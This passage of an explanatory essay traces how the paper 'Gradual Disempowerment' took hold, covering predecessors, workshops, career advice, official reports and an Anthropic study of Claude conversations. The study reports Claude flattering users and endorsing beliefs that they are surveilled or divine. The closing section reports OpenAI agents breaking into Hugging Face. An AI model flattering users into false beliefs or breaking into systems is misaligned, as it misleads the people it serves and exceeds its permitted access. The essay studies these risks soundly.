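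The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that selection need not favour selfishness. People bred dogs to be docile, and customers may choose obedient AI in the same way. They accepted that AI would be dangerous if it began to reproduce without human supervision. The comparison with breeding is a good reply for the early part of the process that "Gradual Disempowerment" describes, but it stops working as people gradually stop doing the choosing.

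Atoosa Kasirzadeh, also a philosopher, came closest to stating the general idea. In a paper she posted in January 2024, a year before "Gradual Disempowerment", she distinguished decisive existential risks from AI, such as a sudden takeover, from what she called accumulative ones. In these, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption, build on one another and weaken society until some event causes a collapse that it can't recover from. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the harms would interact. But Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a crisis, and people lose influence mostly because institutions break down. "Gradual Disempowerment" describes a scenario in which people lose influence because institutions no longer depend on them, even though those institutions may work better than ever.

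Critch wrote about the subject again in October 2024, in a post explaining why he had gone to work on AI for healthcare. He estimated a 50% chance of human extinction through AI-run industry gradually displacing people. His 2021 estimate of at least 10% was for a race to the bottom between cultures, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but he had clearly become more worried. He planned to strengthen industries that look after people, hoping those industries would resist an economy that had no use for humans. The post scored 188 points on LessWrong and 47 on the EA Forum. Kulveit and colleagues quoted the 50% estimate in their paper three months later.

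## Why did this paper take hold?

Readers on LessWrong also liked Christiano's slow failure story and Critch's production web, but people began to treat gradual disempowerment as a subject with its own literature only after January 2025. In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins calls the work of Kulveit and colleagues "the anchor paper" and groups other texts with it, including Christiano's post, which he describes as a precursor. Critch's post had been on reading lists before, but as one item among many on AI safety in general.

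Several advantages could plausibly explain why the paper took hold, and comparing it with earlier works is a rough way to test them. If an earlier work shared an advantage but didn't start a new topic of discussion, that advantage wasn't enough on its own, though it may have helped.

| Work | Name for the danger | What it covers | Does it hold if every AI obeys its owner? | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
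| Alexander, 2016 | Ascended economy | Economy | Largely | A widely read blogger |
| Christiano, 2019 | Going out with a whimper | Companies, government and public debate, briefly | No | A leading alignment researcher |
| Critch, 2021 | Production web | Economy, with governments in one version | Disputed | An AI safety researcher |
| Hendrycks, 2023 | None beyond the title | Companies and armies | No | A machine-learning researcher |
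| Critch and Russell, 2023 | Diffusion of responsibility | Many kinds of large-scale harm | In some of its stories | Critch and a co-author of the standard AI textbook |
| Kasirzadeh, 2024 | Accumulative risk | Many social harms | In part | A philosopher |
| L Rudolf L, 2024 | None | Economy and state | Yes | A blogger |
| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Gradual disempowerment | Economy, culture and state | Yes, they argue | Six authors, two of them professors of machine learning |

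### The name

The danger had already been given several names, including one from Mowshowitz. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he recalls trying out "the 'Phase 2' problem". In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. In Phase 2, they have to keep control of the future while AI outdoes them at nearly everything. The distinction is useful, but the label means nothing without the explanation.

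Alexander's and Critch's terms are easier to remember, but they describe a mechanism in the economy. Someone worried about elections, or about people who prefer chatbots to friends, would have no reason to call their concern a production web. "Gradual disempowerment" names the outcome without specifying the cause. AI safety researchers already knew both words. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had written about the permanent disempowerment of humanity in his 2021 report on power-seeking AI. Mowshowitz compared "gradual" to "slow takeoff", the field's term for a transition to very powerful AI that takes years rather than days. So a reader who knew the field could guess from the title roughly what the paper argued.

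Other people soon applied the name "gradual disempowerment" to work the paper's authors hadn't written. Collins includes *The Turing Trap*, a 2022 essay by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, in the core thesis section of his list. Brynjolfsson argued that trying to build human-like AI pushes developers towards replacing workers instead of making them more productive, which reduces workers' bargaining power. People who start from Collins's list now read the essay as background to a paper published three years later.

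However, a name can spread because people already want to discuss the thing it describes, so its popularity doesn't prove that it caused anything. The interview that Filan (2025) released a month after the paper is a rare case of the same argument without the name. After a conversation mostly about sabotage tests, Duvenaud made much of the economic case in the seven minutes or so before time ran out. A listener who wanted to read more would not have known what to search for.

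Researchers also already had papers to cite, by Hendrycks, Kasirzadeh, and Critch and Russell. But the production web was only one example in Critch and Russell's classification, so anyone citing them for the slow loss of human influence was citing a work mostly about other risks. Having both a name for the idea and a paper devoted to it probably mattered more than having either alone.

### Covering the economy, culture and the state

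None of the predecessors in the table both covered all three societal systems at length and argued that trouble in one would spread to the others. This explanation is therefore hard to test by comparison, because no earlier work had both features and still failed to take hold.

The early reactions count somewhat against the idea that the paper's completeness drew readers to it. Many of the first readers knew only the summary, which barely mentions culture. Mowshowitz agreed with the argument so strongly that he thought it didn't need all six of its core claims. Wiblin thought culture was the most original of the three subjects and perhaps the hardest to grasp. If completeness had been the attraction, culture should have drawn more of the discussion, but the arguments on LessWrong were mostly about competition, ownership and whether aligned AI would protect people.

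The paper's use of social science could have drawn social scientists into the debate, but few joined. Duvenaud told Wiblin in August 2025 that he had come on the podcast partly to give an "insultingly naive version of this analysis", hoping to provoke sociologists, historians and economists into doing better. He also complained that most economists stopped at models in which machines complement human labour and treated anything further as unimaginable. The references to Tilly and Korinek may have reassured computer scientists more than they impressed economists, though no reader in the record says so.

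The paper's completeness seems to have helped more once people began explaining the idea to others. Wiblin took Duvenaud through economic, political and cultural disempowerment in turn, and The Decoder had organized its article the same way. The paper had already divided the subject into these parts, whereas a journalist covering Critch's story of automated companies would have had to divide it up from scratch.

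### Professors as authors

Duvenaud knew that his academic position was useful to the field. He told Filan that at earlier workshops he had been an "AGI-interested mainstream academic" who, he thought, the community hoped would join them and "lend legitimacy". Mowshowitz, whose own attempts to make the case had met with little success, hoped the paper would lend it legitimacy too. He headed a section of his response "We Finally Have a Good Paper" and hoped the paper had put the case more formally and "credibly" than he had. The quotation marks around "credibly" are his, and he evidently didn't think that having professors make the argument made it any truer.

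Outsiders noticed the authors' credentials and sometimes inflated them. *Noah, AI and Gradual Disempowerment*, a post in the Substack newsletter onepercentrule, credited the paper to "six heavyweight AI scientists", though only two of the six were professors of machine learning. One newsletter is weak evidence, but it shows a reader using the authors' standing as a reason to take the argument seriously.

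Some earlier writers on the subject were also prominent, which makes it harder to attribute the paper's reception to its authors' standing. Russell is far better known than any of the six, and Hendrycks was already a prominent machine-learning researcher when he wrote about natural selection. Krueger, one of the two professors on the 2025 paper, wrote the 2020 report with Critch before he became a professor.

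The authors' credentials helped least in academia, where they should have counted most. Many of Duvenaud's colleagues remained dismissive, and he told Wiblin that he heard much the same from people in philosophy, statistics and economics, who asked how a machine could ever do their job. Machine-learning conferences normally hide authors' names from reviewers, so the names shouldn't have helped much at ICML, though a reviewer could easily have found the January version online.

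Professional standing probably helped the paper with editors and podcast hosts, and with readers suspicious of criticism of markets. Duvenaud thought that people tended to treat worries about AI domination as socialism, as if the worriers didn't understand how much wealth free trade creates. Wiblin said that the pro-market outlook was so dominant among the people building AGI, and even among their critics, that they found it hard to imagine another system doing better. A warning that markets might stop serving people is harder to dismiss on those grounds when it comes from Duvenaud, who has run a team at Anthropic and calls himself "a huge liberalism enjoyer", than when it comes from an anonymous blogger. This is a guess about how readers reacted, but it fits Duvenaud's account of the objections he met.

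### A danger that survives success

The paper's boldest claim is that gradual disempowerment could happen even if researchers solved alignment. If this claim explains why the paper took hold, we would expect its readers to include people who no longer thought AI would rebel.

Duvenaud is one such person, at least in part. He told Filan that the current models "just seem like great characters overall", and he had changed subject partly because alignment was no longer so neglected. But he told Wiblin that ordinary research on loss of control was still massively underfunded in absolute terms, and that work on aligning a whole civilisation was even more underfunded, though much harder to make progress on.

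Other people don't fit the explanation well. Mowshowitz fully accepted the claim, though he thought humanity might well fail at alignment first, and he ended his article by warning readers not to assume that the other problems would be solved. If the explanation were right, optimists about alignment should have found the claim most attractive, but they often became its main opponents. Greenblatt thought solving alignment would mostly remove the danger, and many of the alignment researchers Kulveit spoke to planned to leave the problem to aligned AI.

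Disagreement also helped spread the paper's argument. Researchers could accept Christiano's 2019 story and go on working on alignment as before, since better alignment was the remedy. "Gradual Disempowerment" argued that better alignment would not be enough, so researchers who disagreed had to say why. That helps to explain the long replies to Greenblatt.

Critch had come close to this claim in 2021, but his thread with Christiano and Kosoy became an argument over whether the machines in his story were misaligned. Kulveit and colleagues avoided much of that dispute by assuming from the start that the AIs obey. L Rudolf L had made the same assumption a month earlier, and his post also set off a large argument. Of the features in the table, this assumption best explains why AI safety researchers argued about the paper, but it doesn't explain why they kept using its name.

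### The last days of January

The authors submitted "Gradual Disempowerment" on 28 January 2025, after a week of major AI news. On 20 January, Donald Trump returned to the American presidency and revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI, and DeepSeek released its R1 model. The next day, Trump joined the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years. On 27 January, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value because investors were worried about DeepSeek's cheap models.

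These events cannot have shaped the argument much, because a paper with sources from several disciplines takes longer than a week to write. But they could have affected how people read it, since each illustrated something in the paper. R1 showed how quickly a rival could catch up, Stargate showed capital moving into machines with state encouragement, and the new administration made restraint look unlikely.

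Readers mentioned only some of this. Cowen and Mowshowitz both used DeepSeek's model as a topical example, Cowen as a reason for doubt and Mowshowitz as a reason for despair. Neither mentioned Stargate, though Mowshowitz did say that refusing to build superintelligence didn't seem to be "on the table at this time".

Hendrycks's timing was at least as good. He posted his paper on natural selection at the end of March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 and days after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. Newspapers were covering AI risk heavily. People remembered the paper, and Wiblin raised it with Duvenaud more than two years later. But no one built a research area around it, and it predicted selfish AI, which alignment researchers already worried about.

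The week's dramatic news, including the DeepSeek panic, may have helped the 2025 paper get early attention. But it doesn't easily explain why a course guide covered the paper in October and a podcast did in December, long after investors had moved on from the panic.

### Readers who already knew the argument

L Rudolf L's post and Alexander's reply had given many of the paper's readers a month to think about what would happen to those who own nothing once their labour is worthless. This may have helped some of them understand the paper quickly. Mowshowitz thought that Todd, for one, had "essentially got it". Cowen began his post by saying that several of his readers had asked for his comments, so they had found the paper before he wrote about it.

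Cowen partly fits the pattern. He remarked on Marginal Revolution that the economist Robin Hanson had realised a few years earlier that people weren't in control, and was still worried about it. Hanson's concern is that competition between societies no longer weeds out harmful customs, so culture drifts in directions nobody chose. Cowen knew that idea well and teased Hanson about it, but still misread the paper as a claim about collusion.

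Readers who knew the paper's predecessors also came to it with objections. Greenblatt started from Kosoy's and Christiano's earlier replies to Critch. There was almost no discussion on the EA Forum, where many people had read the same earlier work.

Comparing the paper with its predecessors can't properly test this explanation, because each work has more predecessors than the one before it. Kasirzadeh's paper comes closest. When she posted it in January 2024, readers could already draw on Christiano, Critch and Hendrycks, and lacked only the arguments made over the following year. That suggests readers' preparation wasn't enough for a paper to take hold, unless that year mattered a great deal.

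### The authors' own efforts

A simpler explanation is that the six authors promoted their paper for about a year, whereas Critch and Christiano published posts and then defended them in the comments. Some of the uptake therefore came from this promotion, and a less forceful paper promoted as heavily might also have done well.

However, Critch had also campaigned, and kept returning to the subject for four years. It's hard to say how much the authors' campaigning added, partly because podcast hosts mostly invite people whose papers they have already heard of, so a paper's success also leads to invitations.

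### Would it have happened anyway?

The paper may have named a concern that was already growing. Kasirzadeh, Critch and L Rudolf L all wrote about related dangers in 2024, and Duvenaud had been asking his question about life after aligned AGI for several years. They probably arrived at similar ideas at about the same time partly because of the circumstances.

Luke Drago's *The Intelligence Curse* makes the case better than any of these. It apparently came out in early January 2025, a few weeks before the paper, and built on a December post by Rudolf Laine (L Rudolf L) that explained why states have looked after their people. Drago argued that powerful organisations, such as states and companies, will lose their reason to care about ordinary people once AI does most economic work better, faster, more cheaply and more reliably. The name adapts the "resource curse", the tendency of oil or mineral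 wealth to leave a country badly governed. Kulveit and colleagues make the same comparison when they write about rentier states. Unlike them, Drago gave numbers. He put the chance of AGI within 1 to 20 years above 90%, and expected the outcome to be fixed one to five years after such systems became widely available.

If Drago's essay does date from January, he reached the paper's central claim independently, since its six authors must have been well into their writing by then. But by April, when Drago and Laine (2025) turned the essay into a series, *The Intelligence Curse*, the two groups were in contact. The first person Drago and Laine thank for reviewing early drafts is Duvenaud, one of the six.

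The series, also published on a forum as *The Intelligence Curse*, describes companies automating jobs from the bottom up until even exceptional talent is obsolete. Social mobility stops, capital and control of AI come to matter far more than people, and the social contract breaks. The result could be the "gradual—or sudden—disempowerment" of most of humanity. Drago and Laine had their own name for the cause but used the paper's word for the effect. They may have taken the word from the paper, but it was already common in AI safety before 2025.

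The series is a useful comparison because it appeared in the same season, made much the same claim about powerful actors, and had a memorable name but no professors among its authors. It also found an audience, and Wiblin brought it up in his interview with Duvenaud, saying it pointed to similar themes. So in 2025 a text on this subject didn't need famous authors to attract attention, which supports the idea that interest was rising anyway. But Collins lists the series under gradual disempowerment, and no one lists the paper under the intelligence curse. Rising concern can explain why both texts found readers, but not why the paper became the centre of the debate. The most likely reasons for that are its wider scope and more general name.

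Two other works from April 2025 show that readers wanted to know who would hold power in a world with advanced AI. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, which explains how a small group could use AI to seize a state. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that follows a race to superintelligence month by month.

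The coups report and *AI 2027* are both long, and they came out within about eleven weeks of the paper, so work on them had almost certainly started before it existed. A citation to the paper in either one would show little more than that the writers had read it. The subjects of the two works also point to separate origins. The coups report is about power concentration, which Davidson thought much likelier than the outcome the paper describes. In one ending of *AI 2027*, misaligned AI kills nearly everybody, and in the other, a small committee controls the aligned systems. Neither ending shows people losing their influence because institutions slowly stop needing them.

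*AI 2027* almost certainly reached far more people than "Gradual Disempowerment" did. So public interest in AI futures was rising, but the most popular scenario at the time still described a fast AI takeover. That counts against the idea that opinion was already shifting from concern about sudden catastrophe to concern about a gradual loss of human influence.

Duvenaud's explanation for the earlier neglect favours the rival hypothesis, that interest would rise as AI improved, whoever published. He told Wiblin that he wasn't claiming to be first, and that he thought people had studied the question so little partly because the stakes hadn't been high. He said civilisation had been "living in easy mode" because it needed people to function, whether or not they steered it well.

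By the time Wiblin interviewed him, Duvenaud had a recent example. OpenAI had tried to retire its GPT-4o model that month when it launched GPT-5, but so many users had formed intense attachments to the old model that the company reversed course. Duvenaud saw this as an unplanned cultural force directing resources towards an AI system. He didn't count it as disempowerment, because people had wanted the model and got it. Wiblin said he was close to spending half his time in the office interacting with AI. Critch's readers in 2021 had no such experience and had to imagine nearly everything in his story.

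This probably explains much of the difference in audience between 2021 and 2025, but it explains less well why the paper's audience differed from that of other texts from the same winter.

### One case

It is hard to tell which of the paper's advantages made it take hold, because they all came together. Nobody published the same argument under a forgettable title, or the same text under six unknown names, for comparison. Critch's 2021 post differs from the paper in name, scope, sources, authorship and format, and it appeared when AI was four years less developed. Any one of these differences, or several together, could explain why the paper took hold more than the post did. Drago and Laine's work appeared at nearly the same time as the paper, but it also differs in name, scope, format and authorship.

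The choice of predecessors is also biased. People such as Collins look for precursors after a paper has become well known, and they find the ones readers remembered. The comparison leaves out forgotten texts that made the same argument, some of which may have had good names or distinguished authors.

Early attention also attracts more attention. A student who finds the paper through a course guide and cites it makes the next guide more likely to include it. A small initial advantage, such as Mowshowitz's decision to write about the paper at length, could have grown into a large one this way. The record would look much the same whether the paper was better than its rivals or only luckier in its first month. Mowshowitz's and Duvenaud's statements don't settle this question, since they were explaining their own hopes and choices. Nobody seems to have asked the people who took up the subject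 after January 2025 what they had read first, or whether they were already looking for a way into it.

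## What did researchers and institutions do differently afterwards?

By 2026, "Gradual Disempowerment" had been followed by a workshop, an analysis of a million conversations and advice to people to change careers. These took more commitment than citing the paper, so they are better signs that it affected what people worked on, but the paper's own authors had a hand in much of the work.

### Douglas's list of projects

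Much of the interest in the paper had turned to solutions by 29 May 2025, when Douglas posted his list of research projects on LessWrong. He described what he would do if he had far more time. He thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours, and he offered to comment on the first ten one-page plans sent to him. He had received seven plans when he last updated the post.

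One project would work out what happens if gradual disempowerment, misaligned AI, coups and rapid self-improvement all develop at once. Douglas gave an example of how the remedies for these threats might conflict. Putting a country's AI development into a single national laboratory would probably reduce racing, and with it the risk of misalignment, but it could also make a coup easier and weaken citizens relative to the state.

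Other projects would examine assumptions that the paper's critics rely on. Many economic models take property rights for granted, so they can't be used to test whether property would protect people. Douglas wanted researchers to treat property, money and legal rights as things that can fail, and to study when they have failed. He suggested studying company rule in India, the fall of the aristocracy, and Norway, which has oil but has not become a rentier state.

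He also thought some readers had reduced the paper to a warning about competition. Technology can make people act against their own interests even when nobody gains a competitive advantage, as some drugs do. A world government might stop companies and countries from racing, but its officials could still buy votes and flatter their superiors. He accepted that many of the dangers, though not all, would shrink if everyone had an AI delegate that could strike any mutually beneficial deal.

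A commenter disputed Douglas's proposal to build AI that works with people instead of replacing them, expecting full automation to follow soon anyway and a slightly longer period of useful human labour to achieve little. Douglas replied that the period when a person with AI outperforms AI alone is worth extending because it is especially valuable for getting useful work done. Neither estimated how long that period would last.

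### The workshops

Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit organised a workshop called Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria, held on 14 July 2025 during the ICML conference. An equilibrium here is a state of society that could last once AGI exists. The Schwartz Reisman Institute supported the workshop, according to the institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*.

Two of the talks addressed the paper's claim that states treat people well because they need them. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at Toronto, argued that competitive pressure sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell of GovAI, which researches AI governance, answered that if there are only two states, there is an equilibrium in which both maintain their citizens' welfare. Patell's case would apply if two countries came to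 dominate AI, but they might not reach that equilibrium.

Joe Carlsmith asked whether anyone can compete with "locusts", meaning agents that use every resource to copy themselves as fast as possible. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, noted that Carlsmith separated the effort needed to align AI from the disadvantage that comes from having values. This distinction matters for Greenblatt's argument that a careful team need only accept one delay, because an owner who refuses to do some profitable things has fewer options than a rival who will do anything, and better alignment research won't remove that disadvantage.

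After the event, Duvenaud wrote that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to survive AGI, and that the best plan was still basically to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He wished the organisers had pressed speakers for more precise predictions. He also worried that the event would make it look as if experts had the problem under control.

The organisers held their next workshop in San Diego on 3 December 2025, overlapping with the first day of NeurIPS. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* listed Korinek, whose wage model the paper had drawn on, and Millidge, who had argued that owning capital would not protect people, in the draft programme. Korinek, an economist, took part at the authors' invitation.

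*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announced a third workshop, a two-day event in Berkeley in May 2026 on political economy, the role of AI in society, and cultural and moral change. The listed speakers included Critch and Christiano, who had argued over the production web five years earlier. Christiano's subject was "a typical, reasonably-good future", which is close to what Duvenaud had found missing in July.

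Three workshops in under a year show that the authors could keep people interested. They are weaker evidence that outsiders took up the problem independently, because the organisers chose the speakers, several of whom had worked on similar questions before the paper came out.

### Career advice

80,000 Hours now profiles gradual disempowerment as one of the problems it suggests people might work on. The profile is undated, but 80,000 Hours probably wrote it in 2025 and updated it later, because the text describes the paper as recent but links to Wiblin's interview with Duvenaud, which came out in January 2026.

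80,000 Hours labels its profile "exploratory" and gives no score for the problem's scale or how tractable it is. It describes the problem as potentially very important, but is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are and thinks it is unclear which interventions would work best. It concludes that "it's likely some people should be focusing on it", a much weaker claim than the one in the ICML paper's title.

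For now, the 80,000 Hours profile mostly recommends research, by people with backgrounds in history, economics, sociology, philosophy and political science as well as machine learning. It suggests that policy work will matter more once researchers understand the threat better. It lists only four organisations where someone might do relevant research. One is ACS, which led the work on the paper, and another is Coefficient Giving, which 80,000 Hours discloses is its largest funder.

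The profile also makes the start of the process easier to imagine than the paper does. The first firms and politicians to rely on AI don't feel disempowered, because they are winning, and their competitors see their success and copy them. Later, a company's board overrules its AI, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy.

### Conversations with Claude

In the most direct empirical follow-up, *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI was undermining its users' judgement. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain were at Anthropic, and the other two authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, supervised the project. The paper was later a poster at ICML 2026.

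#### What they counted

Sharma and colleagues define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment, or write her a public comment that misstates her position.

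Under this definition, losing a skill isn't disempowerment by itself, as when someone with GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. Deferring to an expert isn't either, unless it leads to false beliefs or to judgements and actions that go against the person's own values.

A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about an illness, but doesn't necessarily disempower the patient. They recorded actual disempowerment only when the conversation contained a sign of it, such as a user regretting sending a message that Claude wrote.

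#### How they classified the conversations

The conversations came from Anthropic's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small Claude model first removed those with negligible relevance, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest for three kinds of distortion, each on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely, such as a user's vulnerability or emotional attachment to the AI. The software then grouped similar cases and summarised them, so that researchers didn't have to read anyone's conversations.

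Sharma and colleagues compared Opus 4.5's ratings with those of human raters, and over 95% fell within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The first filter also missed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

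#### What they found

The table combines the rates in the study with those in Anthropic's summary of it. The mild and moderate figures are approximate.

| Type of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
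| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases were therefore rare, but Claude and its competitors have many users. At the same rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The last column amounts to roughly 720 conversations in the sample in which a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and 270 in which a user seemed to have acted against their values.

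Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe disempowerment potential, at about 8%. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for around 40% of use. In some of the worst cases, Claude agreed with users that they were targets of surveillance plots or were divine. In others, it wrote users' romantic messages in full and said when to send them.

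Claude rarely invented false information. More often, it agreed too readily with what the user already believed, and users mostly asked for this. They wanted to know whether they were right, who was to blame and what to say, and they seldom disputed the answer.

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. The approval rate was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

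Research on disempowering replies could affect how companies train their models. Developers often use a preference model, which predicts which of several answers people would like best, and reward an assistant for answers that score well. Sharma and colleagues had Claude write prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies and kept 360 of them. They generated up to 32 replies to each prompt and picked the one a standard preference model scored highest. Choosing from more replies barely changed how often the chosen reply was disempowering, so this preference model did little to discourage such replies.

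#### Whether the problem is growing

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Signs of actual disempowerment also rose that summer but fell towards the end of the period.

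The rise began soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but continued for several months, which the releases alone wouldn't explain. A shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have been leaving ratings.

Better models could produce such a trend by themselves. Suppose 1,000 ratings include 30 from disempowering conversations and 400 complaints about simple mistakes. If a new model makes fewer mistakes and the complaints fall to 100, the total falls to 700 ratings. The share from disempowering conversations then rises from 3% to 4.3%, though there are still only 30 of them.

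#### What it means for whole societies

Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the harm they measured and the argument of "Gradual Disempowerment". They say people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams work faster and better than people working alone, but their work doesn't reflect their human members' values, more and more of the economy and culture could drift away from what people value. This is plausible, but the study does not test it, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the process the paper describes could happen with or without much harm to individual judgement.

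Their definition also leaves out the kind of power that matters most in "Gradual Disempowerment". They argue that people can be empowered in almost any situation, even a prisoner with limited freedom. By that standard, someone who has lost her job and any influence over the government is not situationally disempowered if she understands what has happened and acts on her values. The first filter similarly removed purely technical work, where AI might be replacing labour.

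The study is most relevant to the paper's account of culture, in which people take up AI because they like it. The ratings suggest that people like some conversations that may harm them. If many citizens took their political beliefs from a flattering assistant, they would also be less able to steer institutions on purpose. But nobody can tell from single conversations whether this is happening, and the researchers couldn't follow a user from one conversation to the next. They also studied only one company's assistant. They call for interviews, studies across several sessions and randomised trials.

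### Attempts to define and measure the loss

Measurement was the first remedy in the paper. Douglas called it the project he most wished he could do, but admitted he was "making no effort to actually do it". Duvenaud has pointed to a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much agency people are losing, and to language models trained only on text written before a certain date, such as 1950. Researchers could test how well such a model predicts later events before trusting similar forecasts about the future.

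Part of the difficulty is that people still disagree about what to measure. The commenter who argued with Douglas about human labour admitted to having no picture of gradual disempowerment that both made sense and matched the paper's claims. More than a year later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argued that even researchers who consider only military AI need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment before they can detect it.

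*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* provides a formal definition, though only for one person and an AI adviser:

disempowerment at time t = V(alone) − E[V(t)]

V(alone) is how well the person could have done without the adviser. E[V(t)] is how well they can expect to do after following its advice until time t, judged by the goals they started with. Someone who could have reached 10 alone and can now expect 7 has lost 3. A benevolent adviser gets a credit, which can offset what the person loses by relying on it.

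Judging by a person's original goals helps with a problem that Kulveit and colleagues acknowledged, that AI could change what people want and then satisfy the new wants. But the model assumes that the person's goals stay the same and only their power to pursue them shrinks. It leaves changes in goals to future work, although the cultural argument in "Gradual Disempowerment" depends on them. It also doesn't explain how to aggregate across millions of people who advise, employ and govern one another.

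Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American policy research organisation, modelled group decisions. In a July 2026 interview, republished by Homeland Security Newswire as *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux described three ways people could lose control of these decisions. For example, if a hospital board were deciding which wards to expand, AI could make the decision without the board, or it could in effect become a voting member. It could also draw up the shortlist, so that the board votes freely among three plans and never learns about the others.

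Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how widely the AI's authority extends. These are easier to measure than influence over a whole economy. He considers the shortlist problem the most subtle of the three problems, but the override rate would miss it because a board can't override the exclusion of plans it never sees.

Work on remedies has also started. At the first workshop, Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute presented Full-Stack Alignment, a research programme to align AI together with the institutions that build and use it. It resembles the "ecosystem alignment" that Kulveit and colleagues had called for, and starts from the view that plain-text instructions and lists of preferences represent people's values poorly. Duvenaud and Kasirzadeh were among Lowe's co-authors on a December 2025 paper about the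 programme.

Other papers use the term "gradual disempowerment" without adding much evidence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* asserts that governments' short-sightedness is the main way gradual disempowerment happens, and rejects the more hopeful view that they could fix it by managing their attention better. Its reason is that institutions come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck, but it doesn't establish that this matters more than the other causes it discusses.

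### Official reports and AI companies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), governments' main scientific review of AI risk, covers several parts of the paper's argument separately. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, and effects on jobs and human autonomy as systemic risks. Loss of control here means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Autonomy means people's ability to make informed choices and act on them, which is close to what Sharma and colleagues measured.

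The 2026 International AI Safety Report appeared on 3 February 2026. More than 100 experts worked on it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). According to its summary, economists disagree about how AI will affect employment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losing jobs could also weaken people's hold over the state, a connection that is easy to miss when the two subjects have separate entries.

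*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites "Gradual Disempowerment". Its section on loss of control warns that AI systems could gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, the same three areas the paper covers. It recommends studying how this would happen and discussing how people can keep meaningful control of institutions.

The recommendation has some weight because Casper and Mindermann were two of the report's three lead writers and its contributors came from 13 countries. The contributors included staff of government AI institutes and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but they took part as individuals, so the report does not commit their employers. None of the paper's six authors contributed, but Casper had spoken at their first workshop, so the citation is not fully independent of them.

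Gradual disempowerment is not among the report's three headline research priorities, which are misuse, models that anyone can download, and AI that resists oversight. The advice for policymakers on AI agents in the economy treats doubts about the agents' reliability as an obstacle to adoption that better safety research could remove. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, more reliable agents would also replace people sooner, so research that reduces accidents could speed up people's loss of influence.

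Anthropic has done the most visible work on the subject among AI companies by publishing the Claude study. In the study's summary, it acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time. It suggests studying users over longer periods and teaching them to notice when they are handing over their judgement. These are proposals, and Anthropic did not announce a limit or threshold that would oblige it to act.

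In spring 2026, Anthropic also ran a pilot in which three external research institutions designed their own studies of its data, using the same privacy-preserving tool as Sharma and colleagues. This could eventually let skeptical researchers check the company's account of its own product, though Anthropic still controls access.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other AI agents also acted without authorisation. These incidents were much closer to the danger AI safety researchers had long feared than to the slow loss of human influence the paper describes. The Singapore report came out the same month, but its contributors had met on 18 and 19 May, so their interest in gradual disempowerment was not a reaction to the break-in.

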